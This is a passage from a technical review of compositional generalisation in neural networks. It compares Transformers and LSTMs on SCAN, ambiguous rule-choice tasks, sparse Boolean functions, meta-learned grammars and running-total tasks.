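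In the step-by-step format, Pruthi and colleagues' Transformers were nearly perfect on random splits for every chain length from two to six. They did much worse on lengths far from those in training, where functions also appeared in positions and pairs that training had rarely or never included. Relative position codes made the models less sensitive to shifts in position, especially with bijections. All the models in the study were Transformers, two of them pretrained. One of the pretrained models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, learned to predict the output of computer programs much better when its training examples included other programs for the same function, but hardly improved on functions without such examples.

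*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* investigated whether networks need any built-in help if they are large enough and see enough tasks. Each task was itself a small neural network, made by adding together $K$ of $M$ fixed weight matrices $\Theta_k$:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k:\,z_k \ne 0} z_k\, \Theta_k\, x\Big).$$

Here $z$ specifies which matrices to use and in what proportions, and $\Omega$ is a fixed output matrix. A multilayer perceptron received $x$ and a description of the task, and had to predict the output for combinations missing from training. With 16 matrices, three per task, its predictions explained 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the outputs, whether the description was a list, a sentence or a set of examples. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

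This success required every matrix to appear in training and no group of matrices to appear only with each other. The 21 basic compositions of the symbol task nearly break the second requirement, because they never combine two bijections, and a Transformer trained on them scored only 14 per cent.

The paper reports that the relationship between scale and generalisation is even more favourable for Transformers than for multilayer perceptrons. Attention, or something else in the Transformer's design, may therefore reduce the variety of training data a network needs without being necessary for composition. The LSTM results on SCAN are consistent with this, since LSTMs began to generalise to "jump" when the data contained enough verbs.

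## Experiments that measure which rule each architecture prefers

SCAN and similar benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong. A network that gets "jump twice" wrong may still have followed a rule that fits all its training data, and the score does not show which rule. Researchers can measure inductive bias more directly by training a network on data that several rules fit equally well, then testing it on inputs where the rules give different answers.

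*What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) explains the method with a question: if f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 6 if f always gives 6, 7 if it adds 3, and 8 if it doubles its input. All three rules fit the example equally well. If a network answers 8 almost every time it is retrained from new random weights, its preference for doubling must come from its design or from the training procedure.

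### Four ambiguous tasks

Kharitonov and Chaabouni used four tasks of this kind:

| Task | Training data | Competing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | One string of a's, paired with equally many b's | Write one b for each a, or always write the same string |
| Arithmetic | One string of a's, paired with twice as many b's | Double the number, add a fixed number, or always write the same string |
| Hierarchy | Four strings of nine symbols, such as aaaabaaaa, paired with b | Output the middle symbol, or output the fifth symbol |
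| Composition | 40 words with their outputs, and some of them also with "thrice" | Write the word's output three times, or ignore "thrice" |

One study trained small encoder-decoder networks of four types, 100 times each: LSTMs with cross-attention, LSTMs without it, convolutional networks with attention, and Transformers. Its simplest measure was the share of runs that followed a rule on every test input. This measure can't reveal a preference when no run follows any rule perfectly, so the study also used description length.

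Description length is the cost of sending a list of outputs to someone who already has the inputs and an identical copy of the network. An output to which the network gives probability $p$ costs $-\log p$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 nats and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. After each message, sender and receiver retrain their copies on everything sent so far. The total is

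$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the network's prediction after training on all the earlier messages. The ambiguous training data always go first. The experimenters then calculate the cost of the remaining outputs twice, once with the outputs that each rule would give, and the rule with the lower total is the one the network prefers. A rule is cheap if the network already follows it or needs only a few more examples to learn it.

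The next table gives the preferred rule and the percentage of runs that followed it perfectly. For composition, it gives description lengths in nats, because few runs followed either rule perfectly in several settings. The counting example had 40 a's, the arithmetic example had 20, and 36 of the 40 words appeared with "thrice".

| Network | Counting | Arithmetic | Hierarchy | Composition: repeat / ignore "thrice" |
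|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | Count, 100 | Double, 94 | Middle, 5 | 43 / 39 |
| LSTM with attention | Count, 99 | Double, 98 | Middle, 30 | 62 / 71 |
| Convolutional network | Same string, 98 | Same string, 100 | Fifth, 100 | 1 / 50 |
| Transformer | Same string, 97 | Same string, 100 | Middle, 69 | 148 / 6 |

The LSTMs learned to count or double from a single example, whereas the Transformers memorised it. But the LSTMs' preferred rule depended on the example. When the example in the arithmetic task had ten a's, 95 per cent of the LSTMs without attention added ten instead of doubling.

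On the composition task, the Transformer preferred to ignore "thrice", so it failed at the kind of recombination that Ramesh and colleagues' Transformers succeeded at. The LSTMs had at most a slight preference either way. When "thrice" was shown with only six words, all four types of model preferred to ignore it.

Larger word vectors made the contrast with the symbol task even sharper. The networks in the table represented each word by a vector of 16 numbers. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni increased this to 64, 19 of 20 LSTMs handled every new "thrice" command correctly, with or without attention, but none of the Transformers did. With 256 numbers, 2 of 20 Transformers succeeded. A variant that resembled a decoder-only Transformer, tested with 64, also preferred the rule that ignores "thrice".

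So Transformers do not have a general preference for composition that LSTMs lack. The test used only one modifier and four new commands, but more examples did not obviously favour the Transformers either. In a version with 1,000 words, convolutional networks predicted the new commands almost perfectly after 20 examples with "thrice", and LSTMs without attention did so after about 600. The Transformers improved only slightly with more examples.

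Kharitonov and Chaabouni also applied description length to SCAN's "jump" test. They compared the correct outputs with those of a network that answers every command containing "jump" with a single jump. The correct outputs had a shorter description length for every architecture, at 7,300 nats against 23,700 for the Transformer and 8,300 against 45,000 for the LSTM without attention. Although both networks had near-zero accuracy, neither preferred this kind of memorisation. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the single-jump alternative also ignores how words like "twice" work with other verbs.

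### More candidate rules

A test can show which rule a network prefers only if the rules give different answers on the test inputs. In the hierarchy task, Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested strings such as aabaa, where only the middle symbol differs from the rest. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed that a third rule, "output the rarest symbol", gives the same answers as the hierarchical rule on all these strings. So they added strings such as abaaa, where the middle and fifth symbols are both a but the rarest is b.

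On the new test, 79 per cent of the Transformers followed the counting rule on every string and none followed the hierarchical rule. The 69 per cent of Transformers that seemed hierarchical in the earlier study may have been counting instead. The LSTMs followed no rule consistently, but they output the middle symbol more often than the fifth when the two differed.

The Transformers' preference for counting was hard to change. Wilson and Frank made a training set of 40 mirror-image strings of various lengths, and all 100 Transformers still counted. When shorter strings were more common, as they would be if a recursive grammar had produced them, LSTMs moved towards choosing the middle symbol, but 95 per cent of the Transformers still counted. Adding brackets to mark the nested structure reduced the share of Transformers that counted to 70 per cent with the first set and 18 per cent with the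 second, but none followed the hierarchical rule throughout.

The attention mechanism is well suited to counting, because a head that gives every position equal weight outputs the average of the value vectors, which contains the proportion of each symbol but nothing about their order. This is a plausible source of the preference, although Wilson and Frank did not test it by altering attention.

The symbol task contained a similar ambiguity between "apply P" and "apply P in slot 1", which only the test with displaced functions could reveal.

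### What the networks do with "thrice"

Wilson and Frank also found a flaw in the composition task. The more words appeared with "thrice" in training, the fewer were left for testing, so perfect agreement with a rule became easier. To fix this, they increased the vocabulary to 100 words and always tested on the same 50, none of which had appeared with "thrice" in training.

Only three of the 1,200 networks followed any rule perfectly, and all three were convolutional. Wilson and Frank then sorted the individual answers by pattern. In the table below, A is the correct output for the word and B is another word's output, so the right answer is AAA.

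| Network | Common answers with 6 examples of "thrice" | Common answers with 36 examples |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | BBB, A | BBB, ABB |
| LSTM with attention | BBB, A | BBB and ABB about equally |
| Convolutional network | Many different patterns | AAA most often |
| Transformer | A and B about equally | A and BBB about equally |

The answer BBB has the right repetition but the wrong word. The wrong symbols nearly always came from words that had appeared with "thrice" in training, much as some Transformers on SCAN treated "jump" as if it were another verb. The answer A has the right word but no repetition. The networks had therefore often learned one half of the command without combining it with the other.

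Wilson and Frank count ABB as compositional in a broad sense, because the answer's length depends on "thrice" and its first symbol depends on the word it modifies. But they found no tendency for a network to use the same B each time, as it should have if "thrice" had acquired a fixed but unintended meaning such as "add two copies of B". Judged by correct answers to new combinations, only the convolutional networks made much progress.

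On SCAN, all four architectures got most of the new commands right once the training data contained "jump" in other combinations, but never with "twice" or "thrice". They did worse when "jump" came directly before one of these two words than when other words came in between. Wilson and Frank suggest that the networks were relying on which pairs of neighbouring words had occurred in training.

### Sensitivity and sparse functions

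Another approach is to measure how complex a network's preferred rule is, without listing the candidates in advance. For functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, one measure of complexity is sensitivity, the chance that flipping one bit of the input changes the output:

$$S(f) = \Pr_{x,\,i}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right].$$

Here $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, $i$ is a random position, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. With three bits, the function that outputs the first bit has a sensitivity of 1/3, and the majority function has a sensitivity of 1/2. Parity, which says whether the number of ones is odd or even, has the maximum sensitivity of 1 because every flip changes its output.

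A function of $n$ bits is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of them. Its sensitivity is then at most $k/n$. For example, the parity of four chosen bits out of 40 has a sensitivity of 0.1. To learn it, a network has to find which four bits matter.

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings with random labels. Both fitted the labels perfectly. Random labels imply no correct answer for other strings, so the networks' outputs on those strings reflect their own biases. The Transformers learned functions of lower sensitivity than the LSTMs did.

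A similar difference appeared before training. With weights drawn evenly from a wide range, Transformers computed functions of much lower sensitivity than LSTMs did. Among 10 million small LSTMs with random weights, about one in 30,000 computed the parity of five bits, while none of 10 million Transformers did. With the smaller initial weights that researchers normally use, both architectures had low sensitivity and the gap was narrower.

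The largest differences appeared when the networks had to learn a specific function. On the parity of four bits out of 40, Transformers generalised well from 30,000 examples. LSTMs reached 100 per cent on the training data but stayed near 50 per cent on new strings, which is no better than guessing. On the parity of all 40 bits, however, LSTMs generalised easily, while Transformers struggled even to fit the training data.

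Bhattamishra and colleagues then put both problems into a single training set of 30-bit strings. The first bit determined whether the label was the parity of the whole string or of four chosen bits. LSTMs fitted all the training examples, but on new strings they were nearly perfect on full parity and at chance on sparse parity. Transformers showed the reverse, and their training accuracy stopped at about 75 per cent, as expected if they learned the sparse half and were at chance on the rest.

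Wrong labels in the training data widened the gap. Transformers still learned sparse parity perfectly when 5 to 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had learned the function without fitting the wrong labels. Some began to fit those labels after much longer training. On ten random functions, each depending on five of 50 input bits, Transformers generalised perfectly every time with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. LSTMs' generalisation accuracy was below 75 per cent, even though they fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones.

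Poor tuning probably does not explain the LSTMs' results. Bhattamishra and colleagues spent about 400 hours of GPU time looking for LSTM settings that would learn sparse parity. Stronger regularisation only slowed the overfitting or kept the LSTMs from fitting the training data at all. Position codes did not help either.

Two results limit this conclusion. After training on real sentiment data, Transformers did not have lower sensitivity than LSTMs. Their advantage on sparse functions also largely disappeared when Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted irrelevant symbols at random places, so that the relevant bits were no longer in fixed positions. The advantage seems to lie in finding the few relevant positions when these stay the same across examples. The Transformer's attention also relied on fixed positions in the symbol task.

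### When the simpler function is wrong

A preference for simple functions helps only if the correct function is simple. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, flipped some of the input bits in the training data but kept the original labels. On sparse majority functions with an odd number of relevant bits, the median Transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. But on most random functions of five to eight bits, the Transformers learned a simpler function than the one that produced the labels, because the simpler function predicted noisy data better.

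Peters and colleagues also designed an experiment to isolate the preference for simplicity. They chose a function for which a much less sensitive alternative predicted the noisy data about equally well. Transformers learned the alternative, and LSTMs overfitted. When they added a loss term that penalised low sensitivity, Transformers learned the correct function, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between sensitivity and success, because changing the preference changed which function the network learned.

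### Choosing the simpler rule from context

In the experiments so far, networks learned a rule by changing their weights. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether a trained network also chooses the simpler of two rules for a sequence it has just read. They trained Transformers on random sequences in which the probabilities for each symbol depend either on only the symbol before it (order-1) or on the previous three (order-3). Every order-1 rule is also an order-3 rule in which the earlier two symbols make no difference, so an order-1 sequence fits both types.

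When the Transformers read a new order-1 sequence, they based their predictions on counts of pairs of symbols, and for order-3 sequences they used counts of four symbols in a row. Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a sequence $X$ of $T$ symbols from an alphabet of $V$, the evidence for order $s$ is approximately

$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \text{fit} - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

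The second term penalises a rule according to how many probabilities it leaves unspecified. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 nats for an order-1 rule and 154 for an order-3 rule. If both rules fit a long sequence about equally well, the simpler one therefore scores much better.

LSTMs showed the same behaviour but needed much more capacity to select the right order consistently. This difference may have more to do with memory than with a bias towards simple rules. With three symbols, an order-3 prediction can require 81 counts, and an LSTM must keep them all in its state.

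The Transformer's preference for the simpler rule also depends on its training data. Deora and colleagues found that Transformers learned to choose the simpler rule when order-1 and order-3 sequences were both common in the training set. Transformers trained only on order-3 sequences used order-3 statistics even for order-1 sequences.

### Whether simplicity could explain composition

In the step-by-step symbol task, the compositional rule needs fewer tokens at each step than memorising whole chains does, so a preference for functions of few inputs would favour it. In other tasks the preference would favour a different rule or none, as a count of the tokens that each rule needs makes clear:

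| Task | Tokens for the compositional rule | Tokens for the rival rule | What Transformers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of bijections, step by step | One task token and one data token | Several task tokens and one data token | Composition |
| Two bijections, direct format | Two task tokens and one data token | The same three | Memorisation |
| "Thrice" with a new word | The modifier and the word | The word alone | Mostly other answers, including the word alone |

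The preference is thus consistent with the Transformers' success in the first row and their failure in the other two. It may also explain why LSTMs could fit the training chains but fail on new ones, as they did with sparse parity.

But low sensitivity does not explain every result. Transformers also learned to combine a permutation with a bijection in the direct format, where the compositional rule and a stored table for each pair depend on the same tokens. LSTMs with larger word vectors handled "thrice" correctly, even though this required both tokens. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low sensitivity is not a direct explanation even for the Transformers' success on sparse functions, and that Transformers may do well in practice for other reasons, such as how they handle long-distance dependencies.

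A more direct test would be to change a task token that should not affect the current step and count how often each trained network's next symbol changes. If the explanation is right, the LSTM's next symbol should change much more often than the Transformer's.

### The part attention plays

Attention could produce low sensitivity by averaging. If it spreads its weight evenly over $n$ positions, each contributes only about $1/n$ of the result, and changing one token has little effect. To depend strongly on a single token in a long input, the network has to concentrate its attention or amplify small differences later.

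Layer normalisation can amplify differences because it divides a vector's deviations from their mean by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, a difference can grow by a factor of up to 316, and if $\epsilon$ is zero, there is no limit. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) notes that either layer normalisation or attention scores that grow with the input's length can let Transformers represent sparse functions. It also proves that when a Transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its weights tend to produce a function of much lower sensitivity. Training is therefore unlikely to find such Transformers.

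In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to randomly initialised Transformers. They prove that, with $\epsilon = 0$ and long enough inputs, such a network almost certainly computes a function whose output, for many input strings, changes little when any single bit is flipped. Parity has no such strings, which fits the Transformers' difficulty with it.

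However, sparse parity and the function that outputs the first bit have none either, so the theorem implies that they are also unlearnable on long inputs. Yet Bhattamishra and colleagues' Transformers learned functions of a single bit on strings of up to 700 bits. Kövér and colleagues' result holds only beyond some length, which these experiments may not have reached. A bijection raises the same difficulty, because changing the data token always changes the output. The theory therefore explains why Transformers fail on highly sensitive functions better than why they succeed on sparse ones, and composition in the symbol task depends on learning sparse functions.

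Bhattamishra and colleagues offer a different guess about attention. The attention weights in their randomly initialised Transformers resembled hard attention, which selects particular positions instead of averaging over many, and networks with hard attention can compute only functions of low average sensitivity. But they observed this resemblance in untrained networks, and they did not change the attention mechanism to see whether the bias towards low-sensitivity functions disappeared.

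Earlier work cited by Bhattamishra and colleagues found that feed-forward networks, which have no attention, can also learn sparse parity, so attention is not necessary for learning to ignore irrelevant bits. LSTMs may struggle because of recurrence, since every irrelevant token passes through the same state that has to preserve the relevant ones. Training an LSTM with attention over its own earlier states on sparse parity would help show whether the difficulty comes from recurrence or from the lack of attention. If this LSTM still overfitted, adding attention would not be enough to overcome the bias of a recurrent network.

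## Models trained to infer a new grammar from examples

Most of the networks discussed so far learned words or functions whose meanings never changed, and the training loss did not reward them for handling new combinations. Meta-learning for compositionality changes the training so that it does. Training consists of many small tasks, called episodes, and each episode has its own hidden grammar, which gives meanings to a set of invented words. The model receives some examples of instructions with their outputs, and must then answer new instructions, called queries. If $S_G$ stands for the examples from grammar $G$, and $x$ and $y$ for a query and its answer, training minimises the average over episodes of

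$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_w(y \mid x, S_G).$$

Word meanings change from one episode to the next, so storing them in the weights $w$ doesn't help the model. It has to learn a procedure for working out meanings from examples and combining them. The weights stay fixed during testing. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, contrast this with more common meta-learning methods, which train initial weights to adapt well when training continues on a new task.

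### One episode

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people and a Transformer the same test. In one version of it, "dax" means yellow, "fep" red, "blicket" pink and "gazzer" green. Three other words are functions, and the model has to infer what they do from examples such as these:

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
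| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| fep kiki dax zup blicket | yellow pink yellow red |

"Wif" repeats the colour before it three times. "Zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. The last row shows that "zup" applies before "kiki". The episode has 14 examples, and "gazzer" appears in only one of them, by itself, as "jump" does in SCAN.

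One of the ten queries is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before "kiki" gives green red green, and the part after it gives three yellows. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, so the right answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green.

### An LSTM with a key-value memory

The first model of this kind was recurrent. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, gave an LSTM a memory with one entry per example. Each entry's key is the final state of an LSTM that reads the example's instruction, and its value is the final state of another LSTM that reads the output. As the model reads a query, it uses its state at each word to retrieve a weighted sum of the values. The retrieval uses the Transformer's attention formula, but each key and value represents a whole example instead of a single token. The model combines this sum with its state, and a decoder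 with cross-attention generates the answer from the resulting vectors.

Lake trained a network with a memory on episodes made from SCAN. Each episode assigned the verbs "jump", "run", "walk" and "look" to the four actions in a different way, and Lake held back the correct assignment for testing. With only the four verbs and their correct actions in memory, the network got 99.95 per cent of the "jump" commands right. The same network without the memory, trained in the ordinary way, got 0.03 per cent.

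The two networks faced slightly different problems. The first was trained on commands such as "jump twice", among others, though the meaning of "jump" varied, so it had practice with "jump" in every position. The changing meanings also gave it evidence that the verbs are interchangeable. Patel and colleagues had provided such evidence by adding verbs.

Lake also removed the decoder's cross-attention, so the decoder received only the vector from the last word of the query. Accuracy fell to 10.32 per cent. This is direct evidence that attention can be essential to composition in a recurrent network, since the memory and the training method stayed the same. But attention was not enough for SCAN's length test, on which the complete model scored 16.64 per cent.

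### The Transformer version and its claim

Lake and Baroni replaced the LSTM with a Transformer of about 1.4 million weights, which reads the query and all the examples as one sequence. They trained it on 100,000 episodes. In a separate experiment on SCAN and COGS, they compared this method with ordinary training of the same kind of Transformer. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

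| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9 | 100.0 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| COGS, familiar structures | 93.9 | 99.1 |

The training method made a larger difference than the choice between an LSTM and a Transformer did in earlier studies on the same SCAN tests. But the meta-trained model still got every answer wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three new structures in COGS.

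On the test with invented words, 25 people gave the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time. The Transformer scored 82.4 per cent when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers at random according to its output probabilities. The scores are close partly because, for a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the normal target with the output of a procedure that imitates typical human mistakes. They chose that share to match human accuracy. When the model instead gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs scored 100 per cent, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

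They concluded that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a standard network, and that its systematic behaviour came from the training data, not the architecture. They also said that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries differ from its examples, but does not by itself extend to other kinds of episode.

### Both architectures on the same episodes

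In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer and an LSTM on Lake and Baroni's episodes. The Transformer had three encoder and three decoder layers. The LSTM had Lake's key-value memory and a decoder with cross-attention. Both models read all the examples alongside the query.

| Queries | Transformer (%) | LSTM with memory (%) |
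|---|---|---|
| All queries in the standard test | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| Two words long | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Eight words long | 64.5 | 10.5 |
| Last function to apply joins two strings of any length | 74.0 | 48.9 |

The overall scores are close because most queries in the standard test are easy. In training, 69 per cent of queries had two to four words and only 8 per cent had six or more, with nearly the same proportions in the test set. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also found that 179 of the 200 test grammars use a set of function rules that had already occurred together in training, with different words and colours. A slightly stricter count by Willkomm and colleagues gives 178. Of the remaining 22, only one contains a rule that was absent from training. High accuracy on this test therefore shows that a model can attach new words to familiar rules, but is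 only weak evidence that it can handle new combinations of rules.

Models also do much worse on some episodes than their average accuracy suggests. In one episode, a word means "repeat twice" and another means "repeat three times", and the only example of the first word also contains the second. Woydt and colleagues found that Lake and Baroni's model often repeated three times for both words, and that 41 per cent of its sampled answers in this episode were right. The later study tested five models on the episode, including the LSTM, and all scored between 37 and 42 per cent.

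### Longer queries

Longer queries lower accuracy even when the grammar is no harder. Willkomm and colleagues kept each grammar and its examples fixed and varied only the query. On queries with functions, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 92.7 per cent at three words to 67.1 per cent at eight, and the LSTM's fell from 88.7 to 14.5 per cent. Both models could still reproduce almost all the examples.

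Much of the LSTM's difficulty comes from handling long strings rather than applying functions. On six-word queries that contained only colour words, which the model had to translate in order, it scored 35.6 per cent when the words varied and 49.2 per cent when one word was repeated. On eight-word queries of the same two kinds, the Transformer scored 64.0 and 98.8 per cent. The gap between the models on long queries therefore partly reflects how well they handle length, and overstates their difference in compositional ability.

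The Transformer's accuracy depends on a query's structure as well as its length. For a function that swaps its two sides, it correctly answered 74 to 78 per cent of seven-word queries when one side was a single word, but 36 to 51 per cent when both sides were longer. The longest training input had eight words, and accuracy dropped to 16.3 per cent at nine words and below 1 per cent at ten.

The LSTM did better when episodes contained more examples than in training. Both models trained with 14 examples per episode. When tested with 40, the LSTM still answered 80 to 83 per cent of new queries correctly, while the Transformer answered 2 per cent. The Transformer could no longer reproduce the examples either, so composition was not its main problem. The extra examples made its input far longer than any in training, and its fixed position codes may have contributed to the failure.

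### Two rules in one query

The most informative test combines two functions: $f$, which swaps whatever stands on its two sides, and $g$, which leaves the order unchanged. The examples show each function alone and both together, with $f$ before $g$ and $g$ before $f$. In this test, mentioned earlier, the Transformer correctly answered at least 89.9 per cent of new queries whose form appeared in the examples, and the LSTM fewer than 32 per cent.

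Willkomm and colleagues then used three functions in alternation. Let a, b, c and d stand for colour words. In the version where $f$ comes first in the hidden list of rules, the query "a f b g c f d" requires the model to

1. apply $g$ to b and c, which gives b c;
2. swap this with a, which gives b c a;
3. swap this with d, which gives d b c a.

They also gave the model the two parts of this calculation as separate queries, with the same examples:

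| Query | Correct order of colours | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a f b g c | b c a | 100 |
| b c a f d | d b c a | 98.8 |
| a f b g c f d | d b c a | 0 |

The Transformer could answer both parts of the query separately but not the full query. In four out of five cases it reversed the entire string, giving d c b a, as if $g$ were another $f$. It was always right when the query contained $f$ three times, so the length of the query and the number of functions did not cause the failure. In a test with the reverse arrangement, with $g$ on the outside and $f$ in the middle, it answered both parts perfectly but only 2.6 per cent of the full queries correctly. Its accuracy on other mixtures of three functions ranged from 26.1 to 98.8 per cent.

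Each of these queries has a definite answer. Willkomm and colleagues checked every grammar that fits the examples and is of the kind used in training, and these grammars all gave the same output. The queries are also within the range of lengths and rule types that the model was trained on, so Lake and Baroni's stated limit does not apply to this failure.

The result resembles the difference between formats in the symbol task. The query "b c a f d" gives the model the intermediate result, as the step-by-step format does, whereas the full query requires the model to compute it internally. Training the model to write out the intermediate result before the final answer would show whether this difference is the cause.

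The LSTM's results on the full queries provide little evidence about composition, because it answered both parts correctly in only 6.9 per cent of cases in the first test and 17.1 per cent in the second.

### Lookup and the remaining gap

An LSTM with a key-value memory can look up earlier examples instead of storing them all in its recurrent state. If the Transformer's advantage came only from this kind of lookup, this LSTM should have matched it.

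One version of the LSTM read only the query and had access to the examples only through its memory. It reproduced 98 per cent of the examples but answered only 24.8 per cent of the new queries, so it could retrieve examples but seldom use them to build a new answer. One possible reason is that each memory entry compresses a whole example into one vector. To answer a query with "zup", the model needs the effect of "zup" apart from the particular colours in the example, and the vector may not keep these separate. When the LSTM also read the examples as part of its input, the decoder could attend to their individual words and colours, and accuracy on the new queries rose to 87.8 per cent.

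The Transformer can also compare every word in the query with every word in the examples, and repeat this in each layer using the previous layer's results. The circuit that Tang and colleagues found in a Transformer trained on a similar task relies on several such comparisons in sequence. Repeated comparison may therefore explain more of the advantage than a single lookup, though Willkomm and colleagues did not test this by changing one component at a time. A similar gap exists for regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. According to *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), Akyürek and colleagues (2024) found that Transformers learned to infer such languages from examples more effectively than recurrent networks.

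The evidence about the LSTM is thinner than the evidence about the Transformer because it comes from one trained network. Willkomm and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between test episodes, not between training runs. They also tested three Transformers that Lake and Baroni had released, and all three failed on the alternating queries in the same way, scoring at most 4.6 per cent. One of the three had been trained without imitated human mistakes, so those mistakes did not cause the failure.

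That network might also have done better with other settings. Training on one episode at a time instead of 25 raised the accuracy of the version that read only the query from 24.8 to 66 per cent. Willkomm and colleagues don't report trying this change on the version that also read the examples. They trained the LSTM for half as many passes through the data as the Transformer, but its learning curve had levelled off.

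### Unfamiliar kinds of rule

Lake and Baroni tested their models on 26 rules that never occurred in training, and accuracy was above 99 per cent. Each rule arranged copies of two colours in a new pattern of eight. A model can answer a query about such a rule by copying the pattern from an example and substituting other colours, without representing the rule in a more general form.

Willkomm and colleagues tested the models on two kinds of novelty. When they paired a familiar type of function with a pattern of seven colours that had appeared in training only with other types, the Transformer scored 95 per cent and the LSTM 89. When they moved a function word in front of its single argument, as in "wif dax" instead of "dax wif", the scores fell to 45 and 30 per cent. Both kinds of rule appeared equally often in the examples.

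Another test used a colour word that stood for two colours, such as blue followed by yellow, whereas every colour word in training had stood for one. The examples showed the word only in combination with others, but contained enough information to work out its meaning. Both models always gave a single colour when the query was the word alone.

### Whether the models are systematic

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the models recombine familiar structures and do not infer rules. A system that had inferred the meanings of $f$ and $g$ would give consistent answers to a query and its parts. They accept that broader training might make the alternating queries solvable, but argue that the models would then have learned one more structure through practice, without becoming able to derive new structures from known parts.

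Goodale and Mascarenhas reach a similar conclusion from their own tests of Lake and Baroni's method, in which the model struggled with rules only slightly different from those in training and made unsystematic errors even on familiar kinds of problem. They also argue that even a perfect test score would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. If a language had just four sentences, "a R a", "a R b", "b R a" and "b R b", a network could behave perfectly by storing them as a list. But the list would not explain why every speaker who knows one of these sentences knows the other three, which is the explanation Goodale and Mascarenhas take the challenge to demand. This objection concerns networks as theories of the mind and does not count against their ability to handle new combinations correctly, whereas the failure on alternating queries does.

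Lake and Baroni, however, claimed that their model is systematic in the way people are, and people also make mistakes. About a fifth of the human answers in their experiment were wrong, and many of the errors followed regular patterns, such as translating each word into one colour. As Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how well people would do on the alternating queries or the unfamiliar rules. People might also find it hard to infer from 14 examples which function applies first. But they could work out the inner part, note the result and then apply the last function, while the Transformer had to produce the final colours directly. A fair comparison would test people on the full queries and on their parts separately, and record how often someone who gets both parts right gets the full query wrong.

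## Tasks on which recurrent networks generalise better

In the symbol task, an LSTM must store five functions and retrieve them one at a time. Other tasks require a network to keep only one small piece of information and update it after every token. On several of these, LSTMs learn from far fewer examples than Transformers do, and they can still work on inputs much longer than those in training.

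### Running totals

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data each architecture needs for two such tasks. In modular addition, the model adds a sequence of numbers from 0 to $m-1$ modulo $m$. With $m = 5$, the sequence 2 1 0 3 4 has running totals 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. With $m = 2$, the task is parity. In the second task, each token is a permutation of five objects, like the cup moves described earlier, and the model computes the combined effect of the permutations.

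The researchers trained models to predict the final total alone, all the running totals after the input ended, or the running total at each input token. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. The test sequences were new but had the same range of lengths as the training sequences. The Transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one, and each had about 4.7 million weights, excluding embeddings. The table shows how many training sequences each model needed when lengths varied from 2 to 20.

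| What the model predicts | Parity, Transformer | Parity, LSTM | Modulo 5, Transformer | Modulo 5, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final total only | Not learned | 64 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Running totals after the input | 744 | 13,400 | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Running total at each token | 2,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 | 80 |

The figure of 2 comes from the best of 15 runs, but the differences between the architectures are far too large to be due to luck. Eighty sequences with an average length of 11 contain about 880 labelled updates, and there are only 25 pairs of current total and next number to learn. There are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 such numbers, so nearly every long test sequence is a new combination of known updates. The LSTM handles these sequences correctly, which is compositional generalisation by the definition used for the symbol task.

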